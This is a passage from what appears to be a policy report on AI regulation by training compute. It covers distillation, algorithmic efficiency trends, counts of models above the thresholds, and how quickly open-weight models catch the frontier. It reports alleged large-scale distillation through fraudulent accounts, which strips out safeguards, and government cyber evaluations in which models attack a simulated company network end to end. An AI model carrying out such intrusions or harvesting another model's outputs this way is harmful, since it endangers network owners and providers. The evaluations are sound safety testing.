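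Few companies could afford a thousandfold increase in the cost of answering every customer. Ord therefore thinks that growth in inference would make open weights less important, because a person who downloads a model may be unable to afford to run it at full strength. This may reduce the risk of mass misuse, but it offers less protection against a well-funded group that needs good answers to only a few hard questions.

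Ord separately considers inference that developers run as part of training. A developer can let a model use a lot of compute on difficult problems, then train it on its best solutions so that it later gives similar answers with less compute. The European rule on private synthetic data covers the compute used to generate those solutions. The state laws cover it when it is part of reinforcement learning, but perhaps not otherwise.

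Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators count inference compute at deployment when they calculate whether a model passes a threshold. The total would then depend on how the model is used. Adding up all use would make little sense, because a popular homework assistant would pass the threshold by gaining customers, while one compute-heavy session on a nerve agent would barely change the total. A regulator would have to assume an amount of compute per answer and convert it into an equivalent amount of training compute. But the conversion rate depends on the task, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control how much compute others use per answer. The regulator would also lose much of the advantage of a figure that a developer can estimate before training and a cloud company can roughly confirm.

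### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many questions and the student trains to reproduce the answers. Good answers from a strong model are more useful training material than ordinary web text because they set out the reasoning and contain fewer mistakes. The student can therefore reach a given level of performance with less computation.

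Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also cite MiniMA, which its developers distilled from Meta's LLaMA2-7B with a fiftieth of the compute.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, if these aren't public, but not the compute that trained the teacher. Generating the answers usually takes very little compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose each exchange had 5,000 tokens, the teacher had a trillion active parameters and the student 100 billion. Generating the answers would take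 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them once about 5 × 10^22, which together is about 2% of the European threshold. If training the teacher had taken as much compute as training Grok 4, the uncounted compute would be more than two thousand times that total.

Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It acknowledged that companies routinely distil their own models, but objected to rivals distilling its models without permission. It also warned that the distilled models might inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee.

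DeepSeek had already answered an older version of this charge in the peer-review exchange that *Nature* published with the company's R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web text, which contains AI-generated answers.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the companies making the accusations hold the account records. The counts of exchanges also don't measure how much ability the student models gained. At 5,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would total 750 million tokens. That is too few to explain the general ability of a model pre-trained on trillions, though it might improve a particular skill. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax could matter much more.

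Even large-scale distillation is weak evidence against the first-appearance claim, because an ability that a student model learns from its teacher has normally appeared in the teacher first. Distillation is stronger evidence against the confinement claim, because a teacher's answers can pass some of its ability to other models even if its developer follows every rule on securing its weights.

Companies also distil their own flagship models into smaller, cheaper ones, and lawyers disagree on how the European rules treat these. *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reads the guidelines as attributing the larger model's compute to its smaller variants, but the exclusion of the teacher's training compute suggests the opposite. The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle might reconcile the two, since it treats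 later development by the same provider as part of the same model. But a student that began with its own large pre-training run looks more like a new model. Until the Commission or a court clarifies this, a provider can't be sure whether it has systemic-risk duties for a small version of a covered model.

New York's legislature included a rule for distillation in the original RAISE Act. According to JD Supra, the rule covered a distilled model only if it had similar capabilities to the frontier model it learned from and cost more than $5 million in compute. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so New York's threshold for distilled models would have been lower than the European Union's.

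The March 2026 amendments removed the clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

The clause would have been hard to apply. A regulator would have had to prove which model's answers a student model had learned from, even though AI-generated text is all over the web. The regulator would also have had to assess how similar the two models' capabilities were, which requires the kind of testing that a compute threshold is supposed to postpone.

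Pistillo and Villalobos would instead multiply the compute count by up to about ten when a developer reuses an existing model, to reflect the compute saved. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and pass the European threshold. The regulator would still need to know that distillation had taken place and would have to choose a multiplier, but it wouldn't have to compare capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments that imply multipliers from 2.5 to 50, but they admit that none was designed to measure the saving. Setting the multiplier too high would put heavy duties on companies for using a common and mostly harmless method, while setting it too low would miss the students that gained the most.

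## What better algorithms do to a fixed line

Distillation, better architectures, cleaner training data and other advances give developers more capability from each operation. Even if every regulator counted FLOP identically, a run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a stronger model in 2026 than it did in 2023. A threshold fixed at that number therefore corresponds to a more capable model each year.

### Effective compute

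Researchers measure this change with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is relative to an earlier date. If this year's methods reach a given capability with a third of the compute that last year's methods needed, this year's efficiency is 3. A run of 10^25 FLOP this year then matches the capability of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run last year.

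Cheaper hardware separately lowers the price of each FLOP, and these savings combine with those from better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

### How fast efficiency improves

The usual estimate that better algorithms triple effective compute each year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and a news corpus, and fitted a scaling law with an extra term that lets the same parameters and data count for more each year. They estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is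 a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

The estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue.

A later estimate uses broader tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Their difficulty was that newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. To separate the two, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, capability C rises with training compute F as

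C = k ln F + b

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b reflects the quality of the methods. They found an average k of 0.168 and, among models at the frontier, a yearly rise in b of 0.297. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6. The range is 1 to 50, mostly because k rests on twelve models in three families. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20.

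The highest of the main estimates measures something slightly different, which is how much less compute other developers need once somebody has reached a given capability. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic AI risk. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, its author found the models that had reached the score with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. The median line for 2023 to 2025 implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average of the lines implies nearly 60-fold. The author's overall view was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

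Catching up is probably easier than leading, because a follower knows the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader got it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A regulator worried that a known dangerous capability will come to take little compute to reproduce should therefore care more about the catch-up rate than about efficiency at the frontier.

The catch-up estimate is rough. A commenter on MIRI's post, apparently Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the results varied implausibly between capability levels, from about 2-fold a year at one to about 30,000-fold at another. He suspected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result, but withdrew the objection after the author removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. He also noted that developers increasingly train models to do well on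 benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute when they run, so their training compute understates the total compute behind their results. Even so, he agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. The post's author then forecast that within a year somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic forecast about 3 × 10^23, or about one-thirteenth of what DeepSeek used. Neither seems to have published the outcome.

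Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when error bars are included. Its writer, who worked on some of the estimates, guesses 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and says the guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range | Compute after three years for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
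|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | About 2 to 6 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | All training, one writer's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 | 2.4 × 10^21 to 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last column is 10^25 divided by the cube of the yearly factor, which is 27 at threefold a year and 216 at sixfold. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, the original run cost about $7 million, and an equivalent run three years later would cost about $260,000 at the lower rate and $32,000 at the higher one.

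The bottom row shows how badly such rates extrapolate. A run of 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP would take a single A100 chip less than two days, and nobody should expect it to produce a model as good as one trained with 10^25 FLOP. The post's forecast covers only one year. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain.

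### Why the average may not fit a dangerous ability

All these estimates measure general performance. Developers work hardest on the abilities that customers pay for and benchmarks measure, and choose their data accordingly. The Epoch AI newsletter argues that much of the apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data, including synthetic data from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a stronger one, kept 97% of that model's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

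Developers have little commercial reason to improve a model's skill with nerve agents. If the efficiency gains came from better data on mathematics and programming, the compute needed for competent help with a chemical weapon may have fallen more slowly than the averages suggest. Models trained on the outputs of a teacher model that refuses such questions also learn little about the subject from it. But a hostile group could deliberately collect the relevant data, and some harmful skills, such as finding flaws in software, are close to ones that developers already try hard to improve, so the compute needed for hacking ability has probably fallen at least as fast as the average.

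Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compared modern language models with an older design, the LSTM. The newer design, the transformer, needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's account. The switch to transformers explains 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, and DeepMind's correction to the ratio of parameters to data explains most of the rest. (The experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation.)

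If larger runs gain more from new methods, a developer trying to reproduce an old ability in a much smaller run gains less. The required compute would then fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Ho and colleagues suspected in 2025 that the rate might differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP but had too little data to test this, so they assumed the rate was the same.

The transformer result also suggests that progress comes in jumps, with long periods of small refinements between them. A regulator who lowered a threshold by a factor of three every year would be too strict for several years and then suddenly far too lenient. Because no one knows when the next jump will come, the average rate is more useful for estimating how long a threshold can last than for setting next year's threshold.

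### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance, because it takes less investment. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, including for the largest investors.

In one illustration, a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller firm with a moderate budget, and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large company gets there first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to abilities that the others can't yet reach.

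The Rosetta Stone paper allows a rough estimate of how quickly a developer with a fixed compute budget falls behind the frontier. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone, with training compute held constant, added about 0.3 units a year. A developer that adopted every improvement without increasing its compute would therefore get better each year but still fall about 0.25 units further behind the frontier.

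The leading developers pull ahead because they also spend more on compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. With the 2- to 6-fold annual efficiency gain it cites, effective compute at the frontier grows 10-fold to 30-fold a year. Large companies may also get the improvements first. Pilz and colleagues point out that these companies employ many of the best researchers and publish less than they used to. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

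Pilz and colleagues describe cases where the lead shrinks. Smaller developers can catch up when performance on a task has a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, which programs solved two decades ago. The closing gap that Gundlach and colleagues describe is a version of this, because loss cannot fall below a minimum. A leader can also publish its weights, which gives everyone the ability at once.

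Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities mostly appear first in the models of the companies that invest the most and spread afterwards, so overseeing those companies helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The companies could also use their lead to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed.

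The account supports a version of the first-appearance claim and contradicts the confinement claim. It also explains why a fixed threshold fails in two directions. As leading developers use more compute and others follow, the threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, the access effect allows runs below the threshold to produce abilities that once required a run above it.

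### More models above the line

In the 2024 blog post *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. Assuming NVIDIA H100 chips at $2 an hour, 40% efficiency and an extra 50% for failed runs, he got about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. He reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent $10 million, probably including France's Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated.

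By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, according to figures quoted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. These counts are partly guesswork for models whose developers publish little. To find candidates from lesser-known companies, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest model known to exceed 10^25. Each year this method picks up more models that are below the threshold, because more models reach such scores with less compute.

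In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the total by projecting how much compute the industry will have, assigning 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes as in past years. They ran the forecast 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

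| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI similarly projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Neither number is a count of regulated models, because some models will be available only in China, for example, and some may not be general-purpose. But both projections rely on a database of notable models, which omits some obscure ones.

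The growth in training compute comes mainly from bigger budgets and cheaper chips, while better algorithms increase what a given amount of compute can do. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has the effective compute of a 2023 run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times what GPT-4 used. Such a model is well behind the current leaders but stronger than the models that led legislators to write the rule.

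### Old dangers below the line

The access effect also gives any threshold a limited life for a particular danger. If the first model with a dangerous ability used M times as much compute as the threshold, and the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, then a model below the threshold could have the same ability after

t = ln M / ln r

years. GPT-4 used about twice as much compute as the European threshold. At threefold a year, that margin lasts less than eight months, and at sixfold less than five. Grok 4 used about five times as much as the American threshold, a margin that lasts 18 months at threefold, 11 months at sixfold and 7 months at MIRI's lower rate of 16. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. At sixfold, a developer could have matched it just below the American threshold by the summer of 2026 and had no duties under any of the state laws. Its margin over the European threshold is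 fiftyfold, and would last between 17 months and three and a half years across the same rates.

Even these periods assume that the first model used the best methods of its day. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP. The two fell in the same band of the index that MIRI's post uses, and the post puts Claude's compute roughly ten times lower. Anthropic already had better algorithms when Grok 3 came out, and its model was probably below the American threshold.

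The formula gives the earliest date when someone could build such a model. Whether anyone does depends on developers and their motives, and the record of open-weight models is the best evidence of that.

### Raising the line or lowering it

Keeping the covered group small means raising the threshold repeatedly. In the forecasts, 24 models are above 10^26 at the end of 2026, compared with 23 above 10^25 two years earlier, and the later years show the same lag. A tenfold increase therefore offsets about two years of growth, and keeping the group the same size would mean raising the threshold about 3.2-fold every year.

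To keep covering the same level of danger, a threshold has to fall each year in proportion to the gain in efficiency. Over three years, the first policy would raise a threshold of 10^25 to about 3.2 × 10^26. The second would lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 if efficiency improves threefold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 850, or nearly 7,000 if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

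In practice, the pressure has been to raise the threshold, as France and Germany wanted the EU to do. Kumar and Manning are more cautious. They say governments can either hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules. They also note that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at roughly 15 a year. A regulator might find that convenient, but they add that this is the right group to regulate only if a model's danger depends on its position relative to the frontier.

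The case for lowering the threshold comes mostly from people who worry about a specific capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries could check that nobody is training a forbidden model. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors have to monitor more and more compute to detect the training of equally capable models. The paper adds that automated AI research could make the compute needed fall faster.

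Lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database had four models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, and it leaves out many small ones. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover Qwen3-8B, a small general model that few people consider a catastrophic risk, and a great many others like it. The regulator would be close to testing every serious developer, which a compute threshold is meant to avoid.

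Raising the threshold is easy for the regulator, but the rules then stop covering dangers that are already known. In Toner's terms, a rising threshold suits duties with a frontier target, such as testing new models for abilities that no earlier model had, but not duties with a fixed-capability target, such as keeping an existing ability away from terrorists. The EU and the American states attach both kinds of duty to one number, so any change that improves the threshold for one purpose makes it worse for the other.

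## Open-weight models close behind the frontier

Better methods let developers match an old frontier model with a smaller training run. Since the end of 2024, several developers, most of them Chinese, have repeatedly done this and published the resulting models. These models are the best available test of the confinement claim, that dangerous capabilities stay within the largest training runs.

### What DeepSeek showed

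The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length, a month later. Anyone could download both. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks, and that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Training V3 took 55 days on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips and cost an estimated $5.6 million.

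V3 is a mixture of experts, so only some of its parameters work on each token. Most layers contain 256 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks eight of them for each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek's models, puts the active share at about an eighteenth of the whole, or 37 billion of 671 billion parameters. Different tokens go to different experts, so the model can store a great deal while doing little arithmetic on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule of thumb gives

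6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, used more than eleven times as much compute. The two models trained on almost the same number of tokens, so the architecture accounts for nearly all of the difference. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3's base model outperformed Llama's on mathematics, coding and multilingual benchmarks, though DeepSeek ran that comparison itself.

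The company's figures are at least consistent with each other. It reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.7 million hours for the whole run, the same as 2,048 chips running for 55 days.

The May 2025 version of R1 was awkward for legislators because the European threshold was meant to catch GPT-4, a much weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that this version took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is well below the threshold and about a fifth of GPT-4's total. It scores 142 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. It was released as a free download while the European Union was writing its guidelines for general-purpose models.

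In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a piece for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration. But the change they describe affects risk as well as revenue, because breaking into a network takes the same ability to work through a long task that customers pay for in a coding assistant.

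### The 2026 models and the two thresholds

Few developers publish everything needed to calculate training compute. The table uses the rule of thumb where a developer has published the number of both active parameters and training tokens, and Epoch AI's estimates for most of the others. The rule-of-thumb estimates leave out post-training.

| Open-weight model | Released | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
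|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion (dense) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Between the thresholds |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | – | 4.9 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | – | 4.2 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | – | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
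| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | At the European threshold |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Probably 40 billion | Unknown | Probably below 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About 104 billion, informally | Unknown | Probably between the thresholds |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | – | Unknown | Unknown |

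DeepSeek V4-Pro is the hardest case. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3% short of the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and distilled them into one. If the compute from these later steps that counts toward the threshold came to a twentieth of the pre-training compute, the total would pass 10^25.

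It is debatable whether all of this compute counts, because the European total excludes compute used to train teacher models, and the specialists were teachers. Rounding also matters, since 48.6 billion active parameters and 32.6 trillion tokens would give 9.5 × 10^24. So an outsider can't tell from the rule of thumb whether one of the most capable open-weight models of the spring has systemic-risk duties in Europe.

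For the GLM models of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, the number of training tokens is missing. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the model that Z.ai released in February, gives 40 billion active parameters. *LARK* (2026), a paper that tests models on proofs about graphics-chip programs, gives the same number for the later GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.2 presumably matches them. At that size, pre-training passes 10^25 operations after about 42 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for the earlier GLM-4.7 implies about 23 trillion tokens, if that model has as many active parameters as GLM-4.5. Z.ai would then have had to nearly double its training text to pass 10^25.

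Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters and calls the model the first open one of that size. Informal accounts say about 104 billion of these are active for each token. If so, training K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, the number *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for its predecessor, would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, would take 2 × 10^25. K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to pass the American threshold.

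The model with the most compute in the table is also the oldest. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 includes another old, dense open-weight model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25. The European presumption therefore covers some open-weight models that few people would now choose, while better, later ones fall below the threshold.

American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022, giving them a reason to economise on compute. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). The controls probably held these companies back, as intended, but they also encouraged the methods that make a compute threshold less informative.

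Developers outside the United States and China can also carry out runs of this size. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters, trained under a South Korean government programme. Its developers planned to use 512 NVIDIA B200 chips for about 70 days. DeepSeek used four times as many chips for V3, though each was slower.

### The same score for far less compute

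In Epoch AI's table, Grok 4, which had the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, scores 147.4 on the Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 148.2. The uncertainty in both scores is several points, so the models are level, but Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute. Moonshot released K2.5 less than seven months after Grok 4 came out.

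At the average rates of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's fiftyfold margin over the European threshold should have lasted at least 17 months. The most likely reason it didn't is that xAI got less from its compute than its best competitors did. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, scores 150.0, and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth as much. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, using about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute.

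Part of K2.5's score may come from training aimed at benchmarks or from the outputs of stronger models, and the index measures general ability rather than danger. But the score is still a problem for a law that uses compute to identify capable models, because K2.5 falls below both thresholds.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually express the distance between open and closed models as a lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score and the open model's release. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the gap in scores is large, and it doesn't show how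 long open models will take to close that gap.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated, using its own index, that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer findings, including longer lags on particular skills. GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind on an index of hacking ability in October 2026, and open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

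In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a technically minded novice, and the hardest suit someone with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. On these tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

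The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on these. From both kinds of test, AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests through most of 2025.

That narrowing is less certain because the overall lag that Epoch AI measured grew slightly over a similar period, and its later estimate for hacking is at the top of AISI's range. AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The result covers only hacking, and AISI says nobody can draw inferences from it about other capabilities.

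AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Public benchmarks, on the other hand, tend to overstate their ability. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI placed its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

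A lag of four to seven months is far too short to support the claim that risk is confined to the largest training runs. It is also shorter than the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues expected in 2023.

### A simulated attack on a company network

An AISI cyber range called The Last Ones best illustrates how one dangerous ability moved from closed to open models. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack has 32 sequential steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

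Closed models finished such an attack first. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's end-to-end simulations, after Claude Mythos Preview. By July, four closed models that the public could buy had completed The Last Ones, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, stalled at about step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been a leading model for hacking.

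UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 then completed the test in one of ten attempts, averaging 17 steps against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. If Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, in the spring, an open-weight model followed about three months later.

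One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, while the leading models succeeded six or seven times in ten. But an attacker with many possible targets can try again, and tokens are cheap. AISI put a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert somebody. The Last Ones has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers included a route that works. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if somebody directs it and gives it a way in.

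K3 was clearly behind on a harder test. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it can get in turning each one into a working attack. The most serious result is the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this with none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

Closed models had the most dangerous hacking abilities first, and in summer 2026 they still had some that no open model in these tests could match. But their lead in any one ability lasted only months. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to build working attacks on Firefox from published security patches.

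The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could point to Moonshot having distilled it from a stronger model, though it offers no direct evidence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who visited several Chinese developers, gives a different explanation in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He writes that these developers have far less compute than American companies but can put a larger share of it into training because they serve fewer users. He ranked K3 third among the world's models at its release, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Closed developers can slow their followers by guarding access to their models if distillation explains most of the followers' progress, but not if skilled research does.

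### Biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models first matched its baseline of PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. Open-weight models have probably passed the same baseline, since DeepSeek-V3 matched the general performance of 2024's closed models by the end of that year. This is an inference from general benchmarks, however, and AISI's warning about extending its hacking results to other fields applies here too.

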